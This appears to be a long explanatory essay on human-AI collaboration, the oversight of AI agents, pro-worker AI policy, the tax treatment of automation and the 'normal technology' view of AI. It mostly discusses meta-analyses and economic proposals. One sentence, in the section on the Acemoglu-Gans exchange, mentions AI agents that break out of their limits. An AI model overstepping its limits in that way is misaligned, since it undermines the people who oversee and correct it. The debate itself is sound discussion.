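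One such problem is legibility. Unger and Narayanan want "white-box" agents, which reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and doubts as they work, so that a person can step in at any of these points. Existing coding agents write source code that programmers can read and change, and they learned from public collections of software that record each step in its development. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world where open-source software had never existed, and developers might have trained agents to produce only binaries, the compiled files that computers run but people cannot easily read. A programmer could run such a program to test it, but could not readily fix one faulty line or build on the rest. Unger and Narayanan expect that programmers would feel replaced by this technology, not empowered by it.

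Unger and Narayanan believe that many professions are now in the position of those imaginary programmers. Law, medicine and many sciences have no large public record of how practitioners get from a problem to an answer, so developers train models mainly on finished work. Unger and Narayanan want researchers to collect "process traces", or records of the intermediate steps, in each field. Companies are already collecting them, but mostly to automate the work.

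The thought experiment shows why readable steps are valuable to an expert, but they may not protect the expert's job. Programmers have the best process traces of any profession and can read everything their agents write, yet their work is among the work that agents have taken over fastest. The traces that let a lawyer follow an agent's reasoning would also help developers train an agent to do the work without a lawyer. Whether readable steps lead to joint work depends on who has the time to read them and the authority to change them.

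Agents' slowness is another obstacle. Unger and Narayanan compare a slow agent to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. You can delegate work to such a person but not have a conversation with them. At present people have to choose between chatbots that answer quickly but superficially and agents that are thorough but slow. Many programmers say that supervising agents has taken away their sense of flow, the absorbed concentration that drew them to programming, and has left them overloaded. Unger and Narayanan hypothesize that faster agents could restore that flow. This seems plausible for short tasks, but when an agent can finish two days' work in an hour, most people will want to do something else in the meantime.

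They also want people to be able to steer an agent continually. Usually, a person gives an instruction, walks away and checks the result, so the "human in the loop" is involved only at the start and the finish. Coding agents already allow a primitive form of steering. *AI as Collaborative Partner* (Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limitation in research on human-AI teams, much of which it calls rigid and turn-based, with people supervising agents that merely follow orders.

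In most workplaces, several people have to direct the same work, which adds a further difficulty. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* describes AI as still a "single-player technology", so a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful assistant has 10,000 private accounts. When the writer's own team added Anthropic's Claude to its group chat, the model followed everyone's instructions and produced a lot of material, with confusing results. This is one commentator's experience, but it suggests that an agent that works well with one person may still lack a way to decide whose instructions to follow in a group.

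### What happens when people and AI decide together

Advocates of joint work often assume that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested that assumption by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare scores on different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g:

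g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. Compared with people alone, the combinations did clearly better, with g = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. Compared with whichever was better in each experiment, the person or the AI, the combinations did worse, with g = −0.23. On average, then, AI helped people, but using the better of the two alone would have given more accurate or higher-quality results.

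Two of the tasks show that the same design can produce a gain or a loss. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
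| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

On 1,000 bird photographs, people with AI would get 90 more right than people alone. On 1,000 hotel reviews, they would get 140 more right than people alone, but 40 fewer than the AI alone. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95 per cent of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88 per cent of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). Participants could have reached those scores by always trusting whichever was right. They fell 5 points short on birds and 19 points short on reviews, so the losses may have come from misjudging when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at making that judgement.

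Across the whole collection, too, combinations gained where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost where the AI was better (g = −0.54). They lost on decisions, where people choose from a set of options (g = −0.27), and seemed to gain on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), although there were too few of these to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance.

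### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments predates the chatbots and agents that people now use. The same three researchers have since set up a review that updates itself, and its October 2026 results cover only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The estimated loss is larger than before, but the old and new estimates are too uncertain to show a real increase.

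On average, the update doesn't support the hope in 2024 that generative AI would make combinations more productive than either partner because it is good at filling in the routine parts of a text or picture. It gives more support to dividing the work, since combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons. Unlike in the earlier review, explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for future experiments, because they looked at many factors one at a time and the experiments differed in other ways too.

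Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the comparison that matters most for choosing between a person, a machine and both rests on a small part of the evidence. That comparison drew on 54 experiments, and the loss shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual ones. The automated method could also have introduced errors. A second AI model, checking samples of 30 papers, disagreed with 10 per cent of the screening decisions and 17 per cent of the decisions made after reading the full text, although it found no wrong figures in the extracted data. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples.

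*AutoAnalysis* admits only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably includes few experiments with the stronger models released in 2026. The pattern in the data suggests that as AI overtakes people at a task, the task moves from the group where combinations of people and AI gained to the group where they lost.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

A formula shows why this happens when a person reviews the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but also changes a share *w* of its right answers to wrong ones. The review improves the results only if

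c × (1 − a) > w × a

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes and spoils 3 per cent of its right answers. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 135 mistakes and adds about 22. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, the reviewer corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes but adds about 29, so the results would be better without the review. In practice the reviewer is also likely to become less alert when mistakes are rare. Shneiderman acknowledges that his framework leaves difficult questions open, including how people can stay vigilant when there is rarely anything to do and how they can keep up their skills for when automation fails.

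The usual reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. The experiments score answers against a known standard, but many decisions don't have one. The patient with the pain device may prefer more pain and a clearer head, which no accuracy test can decide for her. A claimant who has been wrongly refused benefits needs an official who can explain the decision and reverse it. An organisation also needs people who can do the work when the system fails. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) argues that imperfect automation is no more a first step towards perfect automation than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards the other side.

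These are good reasons, but they only justify including a person who can exercise control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make oversight difficult and that long use of them wears down the skills overseers need. If so, a clerk kept on to answer for an agent's decisions may gradually lose the ability to judge them. This is a position paper based on earlier research on automation. The estimates in *AutoAnalysis* don't cover how people's skills change over time, so they can't confirm or refute the argument.

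*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory that used AI agents, provides some evidence on what useful oversight involves. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it and be able to step in before a small error spreads. An agent that works across many systems at once can spread an error quickly, so noticing it an hour later may be too late. Findings from one laboratory may not apply to a benefits office, where the staff have less expertise and more cases.

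### Procurement, standards and research money

A public body can best apply this goal when it buys software. Before signing a contract, it could run a trial that compares its staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same past cases. It can seldom rely on published experiments for this comparison, because few of them test the AI alone. If the AI alone did best, the body could still decide to keep people involved, but it would know how much accuracy it was giving up and could explain what it was gaining. It could also try dividing the task, with the AI checking that an application is complete and an official deciding whether the claimant's circumstances are exceptional.

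The contract could then require a readable record of the agent's steps, actions that staff can undo, and time for staff to practise without the system. To follow Elmqvist and colleagues, the agency would need to let staff or their union help choose the tool, not just comment on its screens. It would also have to pay for the hours this takes, since lack of time limited participation in all the cases they describe.

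Standards bodies could turn some of these conditions into general rules. Shneiderman's model is civil aviation, where flight recorders let investigators learn from accidents and near misses. He would also involve regulators, accounting firms, insurers and organisations that certify products, because customers have little reason to trust a company's judgement of its own safety. A common format for agents' records would be a modest start and wouldn't require agreement on what "human-centred" means.

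Public research funders could pay for work that companies have less reason to do, such as long studies of how AI affects people's skills, experiments that divide tasks between people and AI in different ways, and open process traces, which record how practitioners work in fields such as medicine. Traces are the riskiest of these because anyone could use them to automate the profession that supplied them. A funder could at least require that practitioners agree to the terms on which others use their records. The farmers in the weather project had no say in those terms after they handed over their data.

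### Why "human-centred" is hard to audit

The label "human-centred" is difficult to check because it describes a relationship between a system, the people using it and their working conditions. With the same software, an experienced nurse can stay in control while a temporary clerk with 300 files a day approves whatever appears. Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still had to develop objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks. Without such measures, any supplier can call a product human-centred. The wording has also entered EU law, as "human-centric". Claims about participation can be abused in the same way. Elmqvist and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the term "participation washing" for cases where a company collects people's ideas without giving them any power.

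Auditors could measure how people use their control over an AI agent instead of checking for features such as an override button. The talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* proposes studying when people hand control to an agent and how easily they can take it back. In a benefits office, an auditor could slip known errors into the agent's decisions and record how many the staff caught, how long they took and whether they reversed the result. The auditor would have to repeat the test after a year, since staff who did well in the first week might have stopped looking by then. The agency would also need to protect real claimants from the planted errors and decide in advance what catch rate was good enough. Without a rule requiring this longer test, most audits would probably just confirm that an override button exists, which takes an afternoon.

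## Pro-worker AI and its nine policy proposals

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They judge AI by its effect on the value of workers' knowledge, because a clerk can have full control over an AI system and still earn less if it lets an untrained person do her job. The three MIT economists wrote the paper for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution. It is much more specific about what a government could do than "How AI Fails Us", an earlier paper that Acemoglu co-wrote.

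The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines built to imitate people tend to replace workers, who then lose bargaining power and with it the political influence they would need to change the outcome.

### Why some expertise pays

Expertise, in this argument, means the know-how that a particular task requires. It earns a good wage only if someone needs the task done and few people can do it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days. Few people are qualified to be controllers, because the job requires two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

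New technology can make expertise more or less valuable by changing how much people need it or how scarce it is. Translation software has, in effect, made knowledge of languages less scarce, and the number of professional translators in the United States has fallen modestly. Large collections of digital data, on the other hand, made expertise in statistics and programming more valuable. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000.

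### Five kinds of technical change

Acemoglu and colleagues divide technologies into five categories by their effect on workers. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Category | Example | Value of existing expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | A powered cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
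| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model replaces the old powered stripper | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a blood test and several specialists | Rises for newcomers, may fall for specialists | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
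| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks and lighting that responds to people need new kinds of wiring | Rises | Rises | Yes |

A better tool may not benefit the worker who uses it, because it can lower the price of her work. In an invented example, an electrician installs 100 metres of cable a day at $4 a metre, and a powered stripper raises this to 200 metres. Her daily takings rise from $400 to $500 if competition brings the price down to $2.50 a metre, but fall to $300 if it brings the price down to $1.50.

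Automation reduces the number of tasks that people do, but workers resist some kinds more than others. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that might write the stories, the work studios pay them for.

Acemoglu and colleagues call only technologies that create new tasks unambiguously pro-worker. These tasks require knowledge that nobody had before, so the people who acquire it don't take work from existing experts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs don't always require new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs that people could learn quickly.

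### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need training and either a federal certificate or supervision by someone who has one. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for them.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell the wearer what to do next. "Any kid with a screwdriver" could follow its instructions, and its developers hope to eventually use a robot instead. The tool is automation even while a person still does the manual work. An airline would have no reason to pay $79,000 for skills it no longer needed. Other people would gain, including pilots who would spend less time on the ground and untrained workers who would have a better job than their present one.

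The AMT Assistant requires a trained technician, who sends it photographs, test data and notes. It suggests further tests, completes the paperwork and provides practice cases, as a flight simulator does for pilots. Technicians can do new work with it by diagnosing rare faults they could not have handled before. It also lets junior technicians take on jobs that used to go to senior ones, so it is partly an expertise-levelling tool and may leave senior technicians worse off.

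AMT Liftoff trains the same technicians to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so newcomers don't compete with established workers, and the tool counts as unambiguously pro-worker. But Acemoglu and colleagues admit that in a few years these trainees will be the established workers, and may resent a second version that trains their competitors even faster. They say this doesn't worry them much, because most people dislike competition in practice.

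### Tools already in use

The paper also describes real products and prototypes, but gives much less evidence on wages than its argument needs. The global electrical services company Schneider Electric has an AI assistant that reads sensor data and drafts maintenance reports. Engineers reportedly finish the reports in half the time, but there are no data on how their pay changed. Patent examiners in the United States use a search tool that takes seconds instead of hours to find documents similar to ones they have marked as relevant. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker if examiners use the time saved for deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labour. The authors are themselves helping to develop a tool that would show teachers what each student finds difficult, but it does not exist yet.

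The best-measured case comes from food delivery in China, where couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. Deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 a platform added a program to its app that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers then outperformed the others, as expected given their longer hours and additional months of work. The program clearly helped them, but it fits the definition awkwardly because it let more people do an existing task, as expertise-levelling technologies do, rather than creating a new one.

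A tool's category can also depend on how the employer uses it. In the Pacific Northwest, an assistant called Empowerment Companion gives cleaners with disabilities step-by-step help and checks finished work by camera. Amazon uses an app to manage its Flex drivers and dismiss some of them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools are technically not very different, but they regard only the cleaners' assistant as potentially pro-worker, because its designers meant it to build independence. They can't say whether employers will find it more profitable to use such a tool for surveillance.

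### Why the market might build too few of these tools

Acemoglu and colleagues think too few firms want pro-worker tools, even if the tools make staff more productive. They concede that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence. Their Hamilton Project abstract says that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment". The abstract of their working paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), says only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

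Ordinary economics can explain some of the alleged failures, and researchers can test them. One involves rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm makes $10 million from a product that only its own staff know how to produce, and they receive $4 million of it. If a machine reduces the total to $9 million but makes the staff replaceable, so that they receive only $1 million, the shareholders' part rises from $6 million to $8 million. Managers would buy the machine even though it makes the firm less productive. The paper cites evidence from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that firms do target high-rent tasks for automation, and that this lowers pay. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, which researchers could test by comparing their purchases with those of other firms.

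There are also failures on the developers' side. The largest companies know how to sell automation software and may fear that other products would compete with it. Start-ups build products that those companies will buy, or that make the start-ups attractive to acquire. An economist could test for this influence on start-ups by comparing those that depend on a large AI company with similar ones that don't.

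Acemoglu and colleagues write that an "ideological vision" dominates computer science and treats AGI, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest pursuit. They argue that this vision affects where firms, researchers and funders put their effort. At an MIT Sloan panel, Acemoglu called the ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". This is a claim about what a profession admires, so interviews, hiring records and grant decisions would be better evidence for it than prices. A simpler explanation is that companies pursue AGI because they expect it to be enormously profitable, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Evidence that developers had knowingly passed over profitable tools for workers would help to distinguish them. Acemoglu and colleagues say that, as economists, they have little advice on how to change a field's ideology.

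They also mention possibilities that involve no failure. Pro-worker tools may be harder to build than they think, or less profitable than the alternatives. A firm that expects AGI within a few years would also see little point in buying such tools, which would be rational if its forecast was right.

### The nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies but don't systematically match them to the failures. Most of the matches can be inferred.

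| Policy | The problem it answers |
|---|---|
| Steer AI in health care and education through public spending | Developers expect buyers to want automation |
| Build AI expertise in government | Officials can't judge or buy the right tools |
| Fund research on collaboration between people and AI | Firms invest mainly in what they already sell |
| Award money through competitions | Subsidies can protect weak projects |
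| Tax labour and equipment or software equally | The tax code makes automation artificially cheap |
| Enforce competition law | A few companies' business models shape what everyone builds |
| Give workers a voice | Managers may choose technology that weakens their staff |
| Protect workers' expertise from uncompensated use | Developers take knowledge without paying for it |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Established professions keep out workers whom AI has made capable |

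Public spending gives the government the most leverage in health care and education. Public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and taxpayers fund 92 per cent of school spending. Medicare, which insures older people, could reimburse nurses for treatments they carry out with the help of AI. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage hospitals to adopt electronic records, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. This precedent shows that hospitals respond to financial incentives, but not that the government can pick software that makes nurses' skills more valuable.

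The US federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Companies hired almost 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, so the government can't direct the whole field through its funding, but it could fund studies of how to divide work between people and machines. In some experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, which suggests that such studies are needed. Acemoglu and colleagues would rather award money through prizes, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has done, than pay one supplier to meet a specification. But they doubt that American politics would tolerate the many failures that real competition brings.

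Worker voice covers unions and other groups that represent staff, and safety rules that limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring. In Colombia, for example, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI to watch employees in their homes and send managers screenshots of someone eating at a desk. Such monitoring gives managers less reason to motivate staff with good pay.

The proposal on expertise would give workers more control over records of their own performance. An employee is unlikely to volunteer to train her own replacement, but a firm can train an AI system on her work without asking her. The same worry applies to the process traces that Unger and Narayanan want researchers to collect. It would be difficult to decide how much one radiologist's reports contributed to a model trained on millions of reports, and the paper doesn't propose a formula for doing so.

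Looser licensing conflicts with the five categories. It would let nurse practitioners use AI for work now reserved for doctors, which is an expertise-levelling use and therefore only ambiguously pro-worker. There is a good case for the policy because more competition would give patients cheaper care and nurses better work, but some of the workers facing that competition will earn less.

### How the tax code favours software

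The tax proposal is the easiest to quantify. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the effective tax rate on labour in the United States was 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of an investment sooner.

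Suppose a clerk and a software system can process the same invoices equally well. The clerk will work for $50,000 a year after tax, and the software's owners want the same return after tax. To keep the sums simple, the software never wears out. If labour is taxed at 25.5 per cent, the firm has to spend $50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.255), or about $67,100, on the clerk.

| Tax on software | What the software costs the firm | Saving compared with the clerk |
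|---|---|---|
| 20% (about 2000) | $62,500 | 7% |
| 10% (2010s) | $55,600 | 17% |
| 5% (after 2017) | $52,600 | 22% |

Without taxes, the firm would have no reason to prefer the software or the clerk. At the 5 per cent rate, it would choose the software even if the software processed only 79 per cent as many invoices as the clerk, because each invoice would still cost slightly less. If labour is taxed at 33.5 per cent, the saving rises to 30 per cent. Acemoglu gave a similar figure in his *Nature* essay, *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), which put the tax advantage at 20 to 25 per cent where a machine and a worker would otherwise cost about the same, according to Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*.

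Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4 per cent. Overall welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption. They had presented a conference version a few months earlier, which Brookings summarised under the same title, *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020). That version recommended 9 per cent on labour and 22 per cent on capital, and predicted a 6.5 per cent rise in employment. Both versions recommend taxing labour less and capital more, but the results are too sensitive to assumptions for a finance ministry to treat either pair of rates as settled.

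They also considered a special tax on automation, at about 10 per cent, in case governments could not reach the best rates. To collect it, tax officials would have to decide whether each program replaces workers or helps them, but an assistant like Schneider Electric's could do both. Equal tax rates don't require that judgement, and a legislature could enact them without having a view on AI.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had rejected a similar comparison of taxes on labour and machinery by MIT's Work of the Future project, and warned that higher taxes on equipment would significantly reduce wage growth (ITIF 2020). The Tax Foundation objected that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo ignore the useful work that shop staff can do once self-checkout machines free them from the till. These objections apply most strongly to raising taxes on machines.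 A government could also narrow the gap between the two tax rates by cutting taxes on labour, though it would have to find the revenue elsewhere.

### Is education pro-worker?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the paper's definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more workers a capability makes it less scarce. It is therefore hard to expand workers' capabilities and also make those capabilities more valuable.

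A tool that lets more workers do expert work can raise or lower their total pay. In an invented example, a repair firm employs 100 experts at $80,000 each and 100 assistants at $40,000 each, for a total of $12 million. A new tool then lets all 200 do expert repairs. If their pay settles at $65,000 each, the total rises to $13 million. If it settles at $55,000, the total falls to $11 million, although each assistant still earns $15,000 more than before. The outcome depends on how many more repairs customers want at the lower price.

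Gans points out that education has the same effect. People who could read earned more when few others could, and they lost this premium once schools taught everyone to read. By the paper's test, universal education would be ambiguous at best, yet nobody argues that it was bad for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues say that technologies which fail their test are not necessarily undesirable, and that "socially desirable" and "pro-worker" can differ. They could therefore accept that education is expertise-levelling and support it anyway. They take this approach to ride-hailing, which let almost anyone with a car and a phone become a driver, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average between 2000 and 2018. They decline to call it pro-worker but acknowledge its benefits to passengers and new drivers. This makes their position consistent, but it also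 makes the label less useful, because many of the most useful tools will be ambiguous and a minister who learns that a tool is ambiguous still has to decide whether to fund it.

Gans's second objection is that nobody can predict these effects. The proposed teaching tool might make good teachers more valuable, or it might let more people teach well and so reduce the premium for doing so. The paper's uncertainty about patent examiners and cleaners supports this objection. Gans would rather start, as economists did with pollution, by finding a cost or benefit that the market fails to price. He calls the nine policies a laundry list and sees no obvious link between them and such a failure.

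That criticism is fair to the proposals on government expertise and competitions, which would help a government carry out any AI policy, but it is less fair to three of the others. The tax gap is a measurable distortion in prices. Firms that automate to capture rents can make the economy less productive. And if developers use workers' knowledge without paying for it, the market leaves that knowledge unpriced, in the sense Gans asks for.

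*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes up his critique and adds examples of inventions with unexpected effects. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible. It argues that officials who design technology around today's jobs might prevent such developments, because they know less than the businesses and entrepreneurs involved.

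These examples count against subsidising particular tools more than against changing general incentives. Acemoglu told Brookings that the tax reform would remove artificial reasons to automate while "leaving automation decisions in the private sector". AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually. It did in Britain, but weavers' earnings first fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The American record of displacement and reinstatement after 1987 also suggests that workers may wait a long time for higher wages. In the meantime, AEI would support education, training, competitive markets and stronger safety nets. These proposals overlap with the nine policies more than the title of AEI's piece implies.

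Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, made a similar argument in October about AI agents that break out of their limits. Acemoglu wanted to confine AI systems to safe domains, whereas Gans preferred to let people experiment and manage the harm afterwards. For jobs, the choice between these approaches depends largely on whether the harm can be reversed. A government can change a tax rate in its next budget, but rebuilding a trade is much harder once experienced workers have left and nobody has trained replacements.

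### From nine policies to four

Acemoglu restated the case in several essays in the summer of 2026. One of them, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", appeared in July in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI* and received wider press coverage in October. It argues that the most important step is to shift perspective from AGI to tools that complement people. In February, he and his co-authors had said they had little to offer on how to change the field's ideology.

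The essay describes a coordination problem more clearly than the February paper does. As IANS reports, businesses expect technology companies to offer only automation and plan accordingly, while technology companies expect businesses to want only automation and invest accordingly. Each side's expectation confirms the other's, so a market for pro-worker tools might fail to develop even if both would profit from it. This is the kind of market failure Gans and AEI asked for, and large public purchases could help solve it by showing developers that buyers exist.

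A Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), lists four policies: equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidised demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in high-quality data where experts could sell their knowledge. The advertising tax is new, and Acemoglu hopes it would weaken the business model that keeps large technology companies dominant. According to Yeni Akit, his *Nature* essay also proposed independent public agencies for AI in the United States, Britain and the EU. They would be modelled on the US National Institutes of Health and fund useful projects that companies neglect.

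Alberto Garzón sympathises with the aim but finds the proposals "all too vague" in *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. The tax proposal is specific, but the demonstration projects would need a budget, a sector and a way to tell whether workers had gained.

Acemoglu's programme relies on people having time to build these tools before AI can do most work on its own. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he expects AI to replace less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years, a figure he calls "no more than a guesstimate", and to add around 1.5 per cent to GDP. His historical example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was 95 per cent accurate in 1997, but consumers hardly benefited for twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility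 problems. The comparison is weaker for coding agents, which developers have adopted within months.

AMT Liftoff shows how general systems would undermine the central idea if they arrive soon. A new task such as repairing spacecraft helps mechanics only while they can learn it faster than a machine can. Once machines learn new tasks as quickly as people do, those tasks no longer create demand for human expertise, and there may be no technologies left in the category the paper calls unambiguously pro-worker. The February paper accepts that this could happen but calls it foolish to treat it as certain. Equal tax treatment would still matter then, because a government that relied on taxing wages would lose much of its revenue.

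### What has happened to young workers

The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show AI replacing workers on a large scale. The strongest sign of harm comes from Stanford, where Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They also reported "No Widespread Displacement" in the title of their update. Total employment could therefore look healthy while firms cut the entry-level jobs in which beginners become experts.

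Economists who are less worried point out that graduate unemployment has not spiked. That doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because graduates who can't get programming jobs may take other work, and would then count as employed.

Remote work is another possible explanation for young people's difficulties. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose senior staff work from home may hire fewer beginners. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate. Researchers could look at jobs where only one of the two is a factor, such as office work that is exposed to AI but still done on site, and remote work that AI does badly.

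The cause affects which policy would help. If remote work is the main cause, equal taxes on labour and software would do little for beginners, and employers would do better to bring trainees and experienced staff together. If AI is the cause, there is a stronger case for tools that help beginners learn, like the AMT Assistant. But a firm that can already do without beginners may need a subsidy to train them.

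## Normal technology and tool AI, two opposite conclusions for policy

The tools that Acemoglu wants for workers would take years to spread, and they would help little if machines soon did most work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that societies have decades to adapt. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks they have very little time unless governments stop companies from building AGI. All three reject AGI as a goal and want AI to remain a tool that people control. But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread and to strengthen defences against its misuse, while Aguirre wants a legal limit on the computing power anyone may put into it.

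### How fast a general technology spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, will change economies gradually, through people and institutions, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

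"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological progress into four stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to pass new laws. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Electric motors, for example, barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and learn new ways to organise the work.

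Counting users can hide how little they use a technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The risk of harm also slows learning from experience. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems by trying them out and collecting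 data, but they needed more than two decades because they had to avoid crashes.

### Why a declaration of AGI might change nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to AGI in "AGI is not a milestone", a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone, because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the weapon's use immediately affected the war. They expect AGI to have no such milestone, because no particular level of ability marks its arrival and its economic effects would still depend on years of product development, training and reorganisation.

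Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools. This version could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It might outperform people at enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI, yet it could not learn new skills on the job and would probably fail at many real-world tasks. If its developer declared it AGI, managers and officials would learn almost nothing about what to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, from its effects, and warn that companies have strong financial reasons to declare AGI early.

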